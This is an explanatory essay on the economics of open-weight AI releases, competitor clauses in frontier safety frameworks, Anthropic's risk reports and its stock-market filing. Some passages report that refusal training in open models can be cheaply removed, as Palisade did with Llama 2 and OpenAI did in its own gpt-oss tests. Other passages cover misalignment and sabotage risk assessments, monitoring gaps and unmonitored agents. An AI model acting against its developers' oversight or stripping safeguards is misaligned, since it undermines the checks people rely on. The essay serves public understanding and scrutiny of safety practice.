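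A company that is behind has less to lose by publishing its model's weights, since few customers will pay much for the model when a better one is on sale. Publishing can bring the company users, influence and recruits, and it can still keep some of its sales. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out that Moonshot, a Chinese startup, still sells subscriptions and access to models it has published. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so most users have to pay someone to run it.

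### What a developer cannot take back

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to comply. Meta spent millions of dollars developing the Llama 2 family. In October 2023 researchers working with Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that they had undone the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200.

License terms are also hard to enforce. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes. Meta said the use was unauthorized, but it had no way to switch off the copy.

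Open weights also have safety benefits. Outside researchers can study the model directly, and organizations can use it to find flaws in their own software without sending that software to another company. But most of the harm from misuse would fall on people other than the developer. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. The institute said open models' growing hacking capabilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If that gap holds, a closed developer's restrictions on a dangerous ability delay its wider availability by about half a year.

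### Llama and the July 2024 essay

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, only to researchers who applied for it. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights publicly online. That July, Meta made Llama 2 free for most businesses, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission, and nobody could use Llama's output to improve a competing model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objected that a license with such restrictions did not qualify, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*. A principle of openness doesn't easily explain these restrictions, which mainly protected Meta from its largest competitors.

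In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours to train that version. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, training it would have cost about $62 million, not counting staff or failed experiments. Meta's revenue that year was $165 billion.

Zuckerberg published an essay with the release that openly gave Meta's commercial reasons. He complained that Apple's fees and its rules for apps on its phones had held Meta back, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He expected that if many outside developers built on Llama, their tools would work with Meta's systems and make those systems cheaper to run. He also thought AI was so competitive that Meta would lose little advantage by giving away one model.

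Zuckerberg also made a safety argument in the essay, writing that outsiders could find flaws in open models and that governments and large companies could use the same models, with more compute, to stop less powerful criminals. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute replied in Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for hacking than for biology. A company can use AI to find and repair weak points in its software, but a government cannot quickly make its citizens immune to a new virus, even with a lot of compute.

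Zuckerberg set a limit on open release in 2024, when he said on a podcast that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to publish a model's weights. He said this before Meta had an obvious commercial reason to close its models, so the safety grounds it gave later were not simply an afterthought.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia's $590 billion fall

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests of mathematics and programming. Its license let anyone use or sell it. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier experiments, staff and chip purchases, but many people took it as the cost of matching OpenAI.

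A week later, after DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in American stock market history and nearly six times what Alphabet had lost after the Bard advertisement. Meta's shares rose almost 2%. Investors seem to have concluded that AI developers would need fewer chips and that companies using AI in their own products would benefit from cheaper models.

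The weights had already been public for a week, so openness alone did not cause the fall. It probably made the news more credible, because engineers could test R1 themselves, although they could not check what it had cost. Nvidia's shares rose the next day by about half the percentage they had fallen. Cheaper models had not reduced the demand for chips, and in July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

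DeepSeek's case fits both explanations of openness. It was little known outside China, and the hedge fund that owned it paid for its research, so it could afford to give up sales in exchange for attention. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that publishing was more a matter of culture than of business and helped attract talented people. DeepSeek's behavior after it became famous is better evidence of its motives, because it then had customers to lose. In October 2026, Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* still described DeepSeek's licenses as permissive, with no limit on how much other companies could earn from its models. Of the developers in this section, DeepSeek has the best claim to be following a principle.

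### OpenAI publishes weights again

Four days after Nvidia's fall, Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all of his colleagues agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. The same day, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and gave free ChatGPT users access to a reasoning model for the first time.

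At the end of March 2025, OpenAI announced that it would publish a language model's weights for the first time since GPT-2, which it had released in stages in 2019. By then the downloadable models Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral were winning users, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Altman postponed the release twice. In July he said OpenAI needed more safety tests because it could not take the weights back once they were published. Another possible reason, mentioned in Duan's 2025 report for the Taiwanese news site Anue, is that work on GPT-5 was using much of OpenAI's engineering capacity. Moonshot had published its Kimi K2 model the day before Altman's announcement, so the delay put OpenAI at some competitive disadvantage.

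Before OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025, it tried to measure how dangerous a criminal could make them. Its researchers trained the larger model to stop refusing requests and to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The resulting model still did not reach the "high" risk level in OpenAI's safety framework, and it added little to what people could already do with other open models. This was a better test for open weights than the usual one of asking a finished chatbot for dangerous information, because it assumed that someone would remove the safeguards.

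The models were useful to customers such as banks and governments that wanted to run AI on their own machines and would otherwise have chosen Llama or a Chinese model. OpenAI gave up little by releasing them, because the larger one roughly matched o4-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper products, and two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, a closed model that was better than either. Other companies were already giving away models of that quality, and the decision to release the open models reflected this change in the market more than a change in OpenAI's opinion of openness.

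### Meta closes its best models

Meta's position was changing too. Its Llama 4 models of April 2025 fell well behind its rivals' models, and it had said it would spend up to $65 billion on AI that year. On July 30 Zuckerberg published a letter about "superintelligence", AI that surpasses people in every field. He wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". He did not give competition as a reason for this caution.

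On an earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg gave investors a different emphasis (Meta, 2025, transcript). He said that some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, so Meta had to consider whether sharing them was "primarily helping competitors". He then mentioned safety. He also denied that his thinking had changed much, saying that Meta had never published everything. Moonshot later chose to share its own models despite their size, perhaps because it could rent them to people who were unable to run them.

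In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from a new team led by Alexandr Wang, and kept it closed. Fortune (2026) judged it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Wang later told Bloomberg that early training had "triggered some high risk areas", particularly in biology, according to telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risk acceptable for a model inside Meta's own assistant, where the company can monitor for misuse and add filters. That finding is consistent with Wang's explanation, since Meta could not rely on either protection if it released the weights.

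Commercial considerations also played a part. Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and rule out new safety risks, and that some of its largest models would stay closed. Meta knew that Muse Spark might not match its rivals' next models in every area. If companies released weights just because they were behind, Meta would have released Muse Spark's. Either the biological risk affected the decision, or Meta was already acting as a market leader would, because it hoped to become one.

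Meta partly reversed course in August 2026, when it published a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum and set itself apart from closed rivals. In an essay, Zuckerberg presented American open models as an answer to Chinese ones and argued that concentrated power was the greatest danger of AI. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he also said that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases. The essay described paid versions of Meta's AI, with customers bidding for compute. Once Meta sells access, it can no longer say that releasing weights for free costs it no revenue.

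Meta published Muse Spark Open on October 15, three days after announcing Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it kept closed. Wang cited security and performance as reasons Meta generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The license requires companies with revenue above $20 million a year to get a separate agreement before selling access to Muse Spark Open. This threshold covers many ordinary cloud companies, while Llama 2's threshold of 700 million users affected only a few very large companies.

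Opening in October what Meta had closed in April can also be defended on safety grounds. Kimi K3's weights had been public since July, so another open model of similar ability added less danger than it would have in the spring. Kimi K3's release also gave Meta a commercial reason to publish, because developers who wanted a powerful open model were choosing Chinese ones. Both reasons favored release, so the dates can't show which one motivated Meta. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports that Zuckerberg told a podcast in September that it was "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train more advanced models and not release them. Keeping Wonder's weights private does not strictly contradict him, since people can use a closed model without having its weights, but it leaves Meta in control of its most capable system.

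### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27, which gave outsiders some time to examine the model first. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which two government institutes published between those dates, found that K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws.

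For its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks used to refine the model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4 and released them that month.

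Removing knowledge from a model suits open weights better than training it to refuse, because a criminal who wants the missing skill has to teach it to the model, which takes data, expertise and compute. The reduction was modest, though, and K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor at hacking. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Taken literally, this aim allows Moonshot to publish any model that hacks no better than the best closed one, and that limit rises whenever the best closed model improves.

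Moonshot kept the general programming skills that most of its customers pay for, so the measure probably cost it few sales. It may also have had a legal motive. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before then, but it could have known that rules were coming. Even so, it accepted a lower score on a test where it could have exceeded 90%, and it published the difference. Among the open releases of 2026, this is the clearest case of a developer giving up some capability for safety.

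Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights, and said it rivaled the models of OpenAI and Anthropic, Bloomberg reported. The company had already kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 while publishing many smaller models, although Axios described the closing of its strongest models earlier in 2026 as a reversal. Alibaba's business explains this pattern better than safety does, which is an unlikely reason given the D- that Alibaba Cloud received from the Future of Life Institute's experts in July. Small free models bring developers to Alibaba's cloud, where the company can charge them for its best model, and a competing cloud could undercut that price if it had the weights. Alibaba also invests in Moonshot, so it stands to gain from Kimi's openness.

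## Safety frameworks that depend on competitors, 2023 to 2026

Like Moonshot, the leading American developers have tied some of their precautions to what rivals do, through competitor clauses in their safety frameworks. The first such framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), had only a very narrow competitor clause when it was published in September 2023. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, arguing that one company could not commit to the strictest safeguards alone.

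### From a capability test to a pause

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. For biological weapons, the policy worked in three steps:

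1. Anthropic tested whether a new model could substantially help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such a weapon.
2. If it could, or if Anthropic could not rule this out, the model needed ASL-3 safeguards. These included filters against dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.
3. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would hold the model back and, if necessary, pause the development of more capable ones.

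The third step could be by far the most expensive, because rivals could train better models in the meantime. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the AI policy research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

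In 2023 Anthropic said in a footnote to its safety framework that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help prevent it. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it would also argue for regulation to the US government.

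After this change, a rival only had to be less careful than Anthropic with a similarly capable model. It no longer had to be malicious or close to causing a catastrophe. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle. Many people nevertheless thought the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. It applied them as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company's modeling suggested someone might be able to use the model to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

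The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block content that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around them. Classifiers take compute to run, and they sometimes block legitimate work by paying customers.

Anthropic's post explaining its 2026 rewrite described the cost of the ASL-3 safeguards to its operations as "reasonable" (Anthropic, 2026). But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Dario Amodei later listed aggressive biological filtering among several decisions in his reply to a critic of the company's record, and agrees that those decisions were costly. Neither account gives a figure, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up.

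Opus 4 is good evidence that a framework can change what a developer builds. Anthropic says the RSP led it to develop better classifiers, and it used them on Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous. But the safeguards were ready at launch, so the release does not show whether Anthropic would have delayed a finished model if they had not been.

Anthropic had also loosened the policy twice in the two months before the launch. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4, the next safety level, by the time it reached ASL-3. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company dropped a version of this promise on March 31, 2025, because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". When Obsolete asked about the promise, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to changes made in October 2024.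 The policy still described the capabilities that would require ASL-4, but not the detailed warning tests that Anthropic had promised.

On May 14, eight days before the launch, Anthropic made a second change, deciding that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as technically skilled employees, from stealing a model. It argued that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely if someone found a general way around the filters. The argument is reasonable, but the change relaxed the standard just before Anthropic had to meet it.

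### Google's and OpenAI's clauses

In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a clause to its safety framework under which Google's adoption of the framework's procedures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It wrote that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless developers apply them broadly, and it recommended these safeguards for the whole industry. The clause is broad, and Google set no specific test for when it applies.

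OpenAI was more precise two months later. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability, meaning that it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create unprecedented new ways, also needs them during development. But if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It promised that it would first meet four conditions:

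- It would rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that competitive pressure, rather than safety, governs the company's decisions, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that the "race to the bottom is speeding up". The conditions limit what OpenAI can do, and a public acknowledgment would let outsiders challenge its reasoning, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on whether its safeguards are good enough.

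The third condition is also weaker than it looks, because each developer can truthfully say that it adds little to a danger that already exists. In an invented example, one unguarded model creates a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each further unguarded model adds only 0.1 percentage points, because most people who would misuse it could already use the first. The second developer to drop its safeguards raises the risk from 1% to 1.1%. If eight more follow with the same argument, the risk reaches 1.9%. Any one developer that then restored its safeguards would lower the risk by at most 0.1 points, so even the first has an excuse not to restore them.

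OpenAI's fourth condition would slow this process, because OpenAI would still have to be more careful than the least careful developer. But OpenAI could lower its safeguards again each time that developer did.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic wrote that a collective action problem had driven the change, because total AI risk depends on several developers. If one paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

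Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its post, Anthropic also blamed slow government action and the difficulty of proving that a model had crossed a threshold, and said that some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organization RAND ranks the security of model weights on five levels and considers the highest, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

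Anthropic then separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development activity, and systematically testing its models' behavior. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that nobody, including a leading state, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model. This would probably require RAND's fourth level of security. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" such recommendations unilaterally.

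Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against biological and chemical weapons.

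Anthropic also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it expects it can achieve but that are "not hard commitments". It says publishing them should help staff prioritize work that can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", an unusually direct admission of commercial pressure in a safety framework.

Any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make Anthropic's argument about falling behind. OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly about Google in 2015. The argument cannot be correct for all of these companies, though it may be for one, and each has a financial interest in believing it. Dropping the promise to pause also removed potentially the most expensive obligation in the policy. Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether concern for safety or for the business mattered more, because both favored the change.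 Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year, so it was not a hasty response to a rival's launch.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic set out three situations in an appendix to the policy in which competitors' behavior would require it to do more:

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
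| Competitors have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk, delaying as needed |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard significantly reduces an important risk and that Anthropic could adopt it for similar or less effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

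None of these promises requires a delay in the situation that worries people most, when several developers are close together and one is careless. If three of Anthropic's four close competitors had excellent safeguards but the fourth did not, the second promise would not apply. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies.

The first promise applies when a developer leads its competitors, so caution puts it at relatively little disadvantage. In the Armstrong model, a developer with a large enough lead takes full precautions out of self-interest. A real company might instead use its lead to earn more, so the promise has some value, but it ends when the company loses its lead.

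In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could also pause in other circumstances. By version 3.4, in July, it said it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent, so Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking any rule. Its leaders' support for a joint slowdown in September 2026 is consistent with the new policy, since a joint slowdown would not require Anthropic to fall behind.

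### Whether the old promise discouraged honesty

Critics say that a safety promise matters most when a developer would lose customers or its lead by waiting, so a promise that yields to competition fails when people need it. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, listed Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy among actions that he thought contradicted the company's stated concern about safety. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and says the company broke promises that many people had relied on.

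Defenders of the change argue that the old promise was harmful. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to stop for months or years, which gave its staff a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. The public would then underestimate the danger, and the promise would not produce a pause either.

Events in February 2026 fit both views. The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confirming this was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It published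 a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a higher one. Defenders can say that Anthropic was right to stop making vague judgments in which it had a stake, while critics can answer that it removed a rule its models were about to trigger.

Opus 4 counts somewhat against the defenders' view. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to that model without strong evidence that it had to, despite the cost. But it already had classifiers it could afford to use. It would have been much more tempted to find that a model was still below the threshold if crossing it had required a long pause, or security that nobody yet knew how to build.

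If the defenders are right, Anthropic should now be more willing to say that a model has crossed a threshold, because saying so no longer implies a pause. The threshold for automated AI research is a test of this prediction, and it also determines which models count as "highly capable" in the appendix.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". It clarified in April that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. The two differ because doubling the amount of research work does not necessarily double progress. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example with a baseline in which more compute and better methods together produce a ninefold gain in a year. Doubling the rate of progress would then produce a gain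 of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year.

Version 3.4 also narrowed what counts as crossing the threshold. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI, and AI's help keeps it at the usual rate, then AI has doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress might only be continuing at a steady rate, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of AI rapidly improving itself. A model can also cross the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

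Four months after this revision, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's Ajeya Cotra, commenting on colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

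Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on November 5 that the company would report within weeks on its standing under the RSP. The long argument over the definition shows that the threshold was still hard to judge after the pause was removed. Anthropic wrote in July that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own reasoning would have reduced its influence over safety. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for careless competitors, which would have given it a reason to play down the extra risk from its models. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and offered something else. They prefer the third because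 they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment a company will not follow.

They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and pausing to keep it would have credibly warned governments. They expect less attention if Anthropic instead publishes a report acknowledging high risk and defending the release. They worry less than some critics because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

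How much the public lost when Anthropic gave up the promise depends on whether the company would have kept it. If Anthropic would have paused for even a few months, the public lost a real protection. Otherwise, the public lost little except the embarrassment that breaking the promise would have caused the company. Nobody can settle this, because Anthropic changed the policy before it had to choose whether to pause.

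Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will use Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised more, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. These measures would have been a relatively small burden and would not have depended on competitors. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

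### Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic mainly offered disclosure in place of the promise. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report covering its public models and some internal ones, and explain in it why the benefits of its models justify the risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP make the final decision.

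These reports have revealed things Anthropic would probably have preferred not to announce. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Classifiers were the main safeguard it had introduced with Opus 4, so the gap shows that a promise to maintain a safeguard means little unless someone checks that it works. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

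METR has criticized the reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports more than their conclusions. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported the first report's argument that the risk from automated research was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

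Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not look for evidence that the company had left out. Anthropic could have removed passages from the review or blocked its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers learn about such a veto only if the company allows the review to appear. Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

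METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on much more internal data. METR again agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The RSP requires an outside review only if a model is highly capable and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply. In April, it reduced its control over the process by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request reviews at other times and approve the reviewer.

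In July, Anthropic stopped promising to share unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with a few passages removed. Anthropic says it made the change because the company is growing and some of the information is highly sensitive. The change still matters because staff who know the full facts are among the few people who could object if the public version were misleading.

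Reviewers can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop a release, and competition limits what they can tell the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the information was commercially sensitive and would also show other companies how to speed up, which would make the risks worse.

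## Revenue, compute contracts and Anthropic's stock market listing, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic kept commercially sensitive research figures out of METR's published assessment, but US law required it to publish detailed accounts before selling shares to the public. It filed for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and its shares began trading on November 19. The filing gave outsiders their first detailed look at the finances of a company that gets almost all its revenue from selling AI models, including how much it earns, owes and could lose by waiting.

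### Revenue and losses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue grew more than ninefold in 2024 and almost twelvefold in 2025. In the table below, Anthropic's results up to June 2026 come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and its third-quarter results come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports.

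| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Anthropic's operating result | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | Loss of $2.98 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Loss of $8.06 billion | $13.07 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Loss of $693 million | – |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Loss of $567 million | About $10 billion |

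OpenAI's revenue was almost three times Anthropic's in 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's. The Information reported that OpenAI had an operating loss of $7.8 billion on revenue of $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.80 for every dollar it earned, and Anthropic spent about the same. A year later, Anthropic was spending $1.04 for every dollar it earned. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's losses grew, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

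Anthropic returned to a loss in the third quarter mainly because it spent $5 billion on compute rented at short notice. It pays much more for this compute than for similar compute under its multi-year contracts. A developer can therefore lower its costs by signing long contracts, but it then has to pay for the chips whether or not it has a new model to sell.

Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is a poor guide to the health of the business. About $72.4 billion of it was a paper loss on convertible notes and similar instruments, which rose in value along with the company, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The operating loss was only $0.7 billion, and other items below the operating line made up about $7.7 billion. Thezvi thinks investors should treat the notes as already converted into shares. In that case, the notes spread ownership of Anthropic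 among more people rather than requiring the company to find $72 billion in cash.

Under the same accounting rule, if Anthropic had held back a model for months and the company's value had fallen as a result, it would have reported a smaller net loss.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Anthropic charges most of its customers by how much they use its models, and it expects these charges to remain the "substantial majority" of its revenue. Its main customers are businesses. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year.

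OpenAI has far more individual users, and most of them pay nothing. OpenAI pays for the compute that free users' conversations require, and earns nothing from those conversations unless someone else pays. In 2024 Altman called advertising "a last resort". In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States for people using the free version of ChatGPT and Go, its cheapest subscription.

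OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would not show users' conversations to advertisers, and that it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned when OpenAI began testing ads in February, wrote in the New York Times that the first ads would probably follow these rules. She worried that later ones would not, because advertising revenue would give OpenAI a strong incentive to override its own rules.

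Her argument is about how a promise holds up as it becomes more expensive to keep. In February 2026 OpenAI had hardly any advertising revenue to lose by keeping its word. If ads came to pay for most free users, a change that made ChatGPT less flattering and also less popular would reduce advertising sales as well as subscriptions. OpenAI may still follow the rules, and advertisers may avoid a chatbot that people distrust.

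Anthropic announced that month that it would keep ads out of Claude, and ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots. The promise gave up little revenue, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. Charging by use also gives Anthropic an incentive to have its models do longer tasks or write longer answers. Business customers have a reason to resist that, because they see the cost on their bills.

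### Rivals with other sources of money

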